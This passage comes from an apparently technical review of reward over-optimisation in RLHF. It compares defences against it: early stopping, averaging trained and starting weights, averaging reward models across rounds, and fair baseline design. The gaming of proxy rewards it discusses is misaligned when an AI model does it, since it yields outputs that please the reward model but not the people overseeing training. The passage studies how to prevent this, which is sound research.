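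This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that resetting the reference policy to the current policy improves results. A difference in penalty strength may explain this. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.3 in their run with resets, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, which would do little to prevent over-optimisation within a round. Wolf and colleagues say early stopping is important for developers who do not restart from the supervised model. Stopping each round near its peak would give the next round a better starting point, much as in Karwowski and colleagues' proposal to pause training and collect more feedback.

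### Averaging weights

After a run has gone too far, a developer can also move back towards the starting model by averaging the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+a\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Setting $a$ = 0 gives the starting model, and $a$ = 1 gives the trained one. After a finished run, the developer can produce a model for any value in between, even without saved checkpoints, but still needs a way to judge which is best.

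In the idealised setting with one logit per answer, averaging the trained logits with the starting logits gives exactly the same policies as stopping early. Natural policy gradient raises each logit by η times the reward at every step, so an equal average gives the policy from halfway through the run.

In least squares, averaging is cruder than early stopping. Early stopping mostly discards what the model would have learned in directions where the features hardly vary, while averaging a fully trained model with a starting point of zero keeps the same fraction in every direction. With $a$ = 0.5, averaging discards half of what the model learned reliably and keeps half of the noise. These results don't establish what happens in a language model, where the path between the starting and trained parameters is not straight.

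Wolf and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on averaging policies. In some runs, each round of PPO began from an average of the previous round's starting and final policies. These policies improved steadily from round to round, unlike those that continued from the last policy, but they did not fully match policies that restarted from the supervised model. Averaging also failed to restore runs that had over-optimised badly. It worked better with a larger reward model, possibly because the policies had degraded less. The averages served only as starting points for further training, so the results do not show whether an averaged policy is better than an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

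Wolf and colleagues also averaged the weights of the reward models from successive rounds. This worked about as well as using the latest reward model alone, with a noticeable difference only at medium KL divergences.

### Early stopping as a baseline

Few studies compare another defence with a run whose stopping point was chosen to give good results. Ackermann and colleagues did, and a tuned KL penalty still improved their win rates by 4 to 9 percentage points.

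Dai and colleagues tested constrained PPO, which builds on the idea of early stopping but limits the proxy reward while training continues. Stopping training would have kept the gold reward from changing further, so constrained PPO is a poor substitute for an early-stopped baseline.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the experiment. To find out whether a method raises the gold-reward curve, researchers can compare the highest gold reward that each method reaches. This gives early stopping an advantage that no developer has in practice, so a method that still does better has probably improved the training itself. To find out which method a developer should use, researchers need to choose the stopping point with a signal the developer would have, then evaluate the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. They should also choose from the same number of settings and checkpoints for each method.
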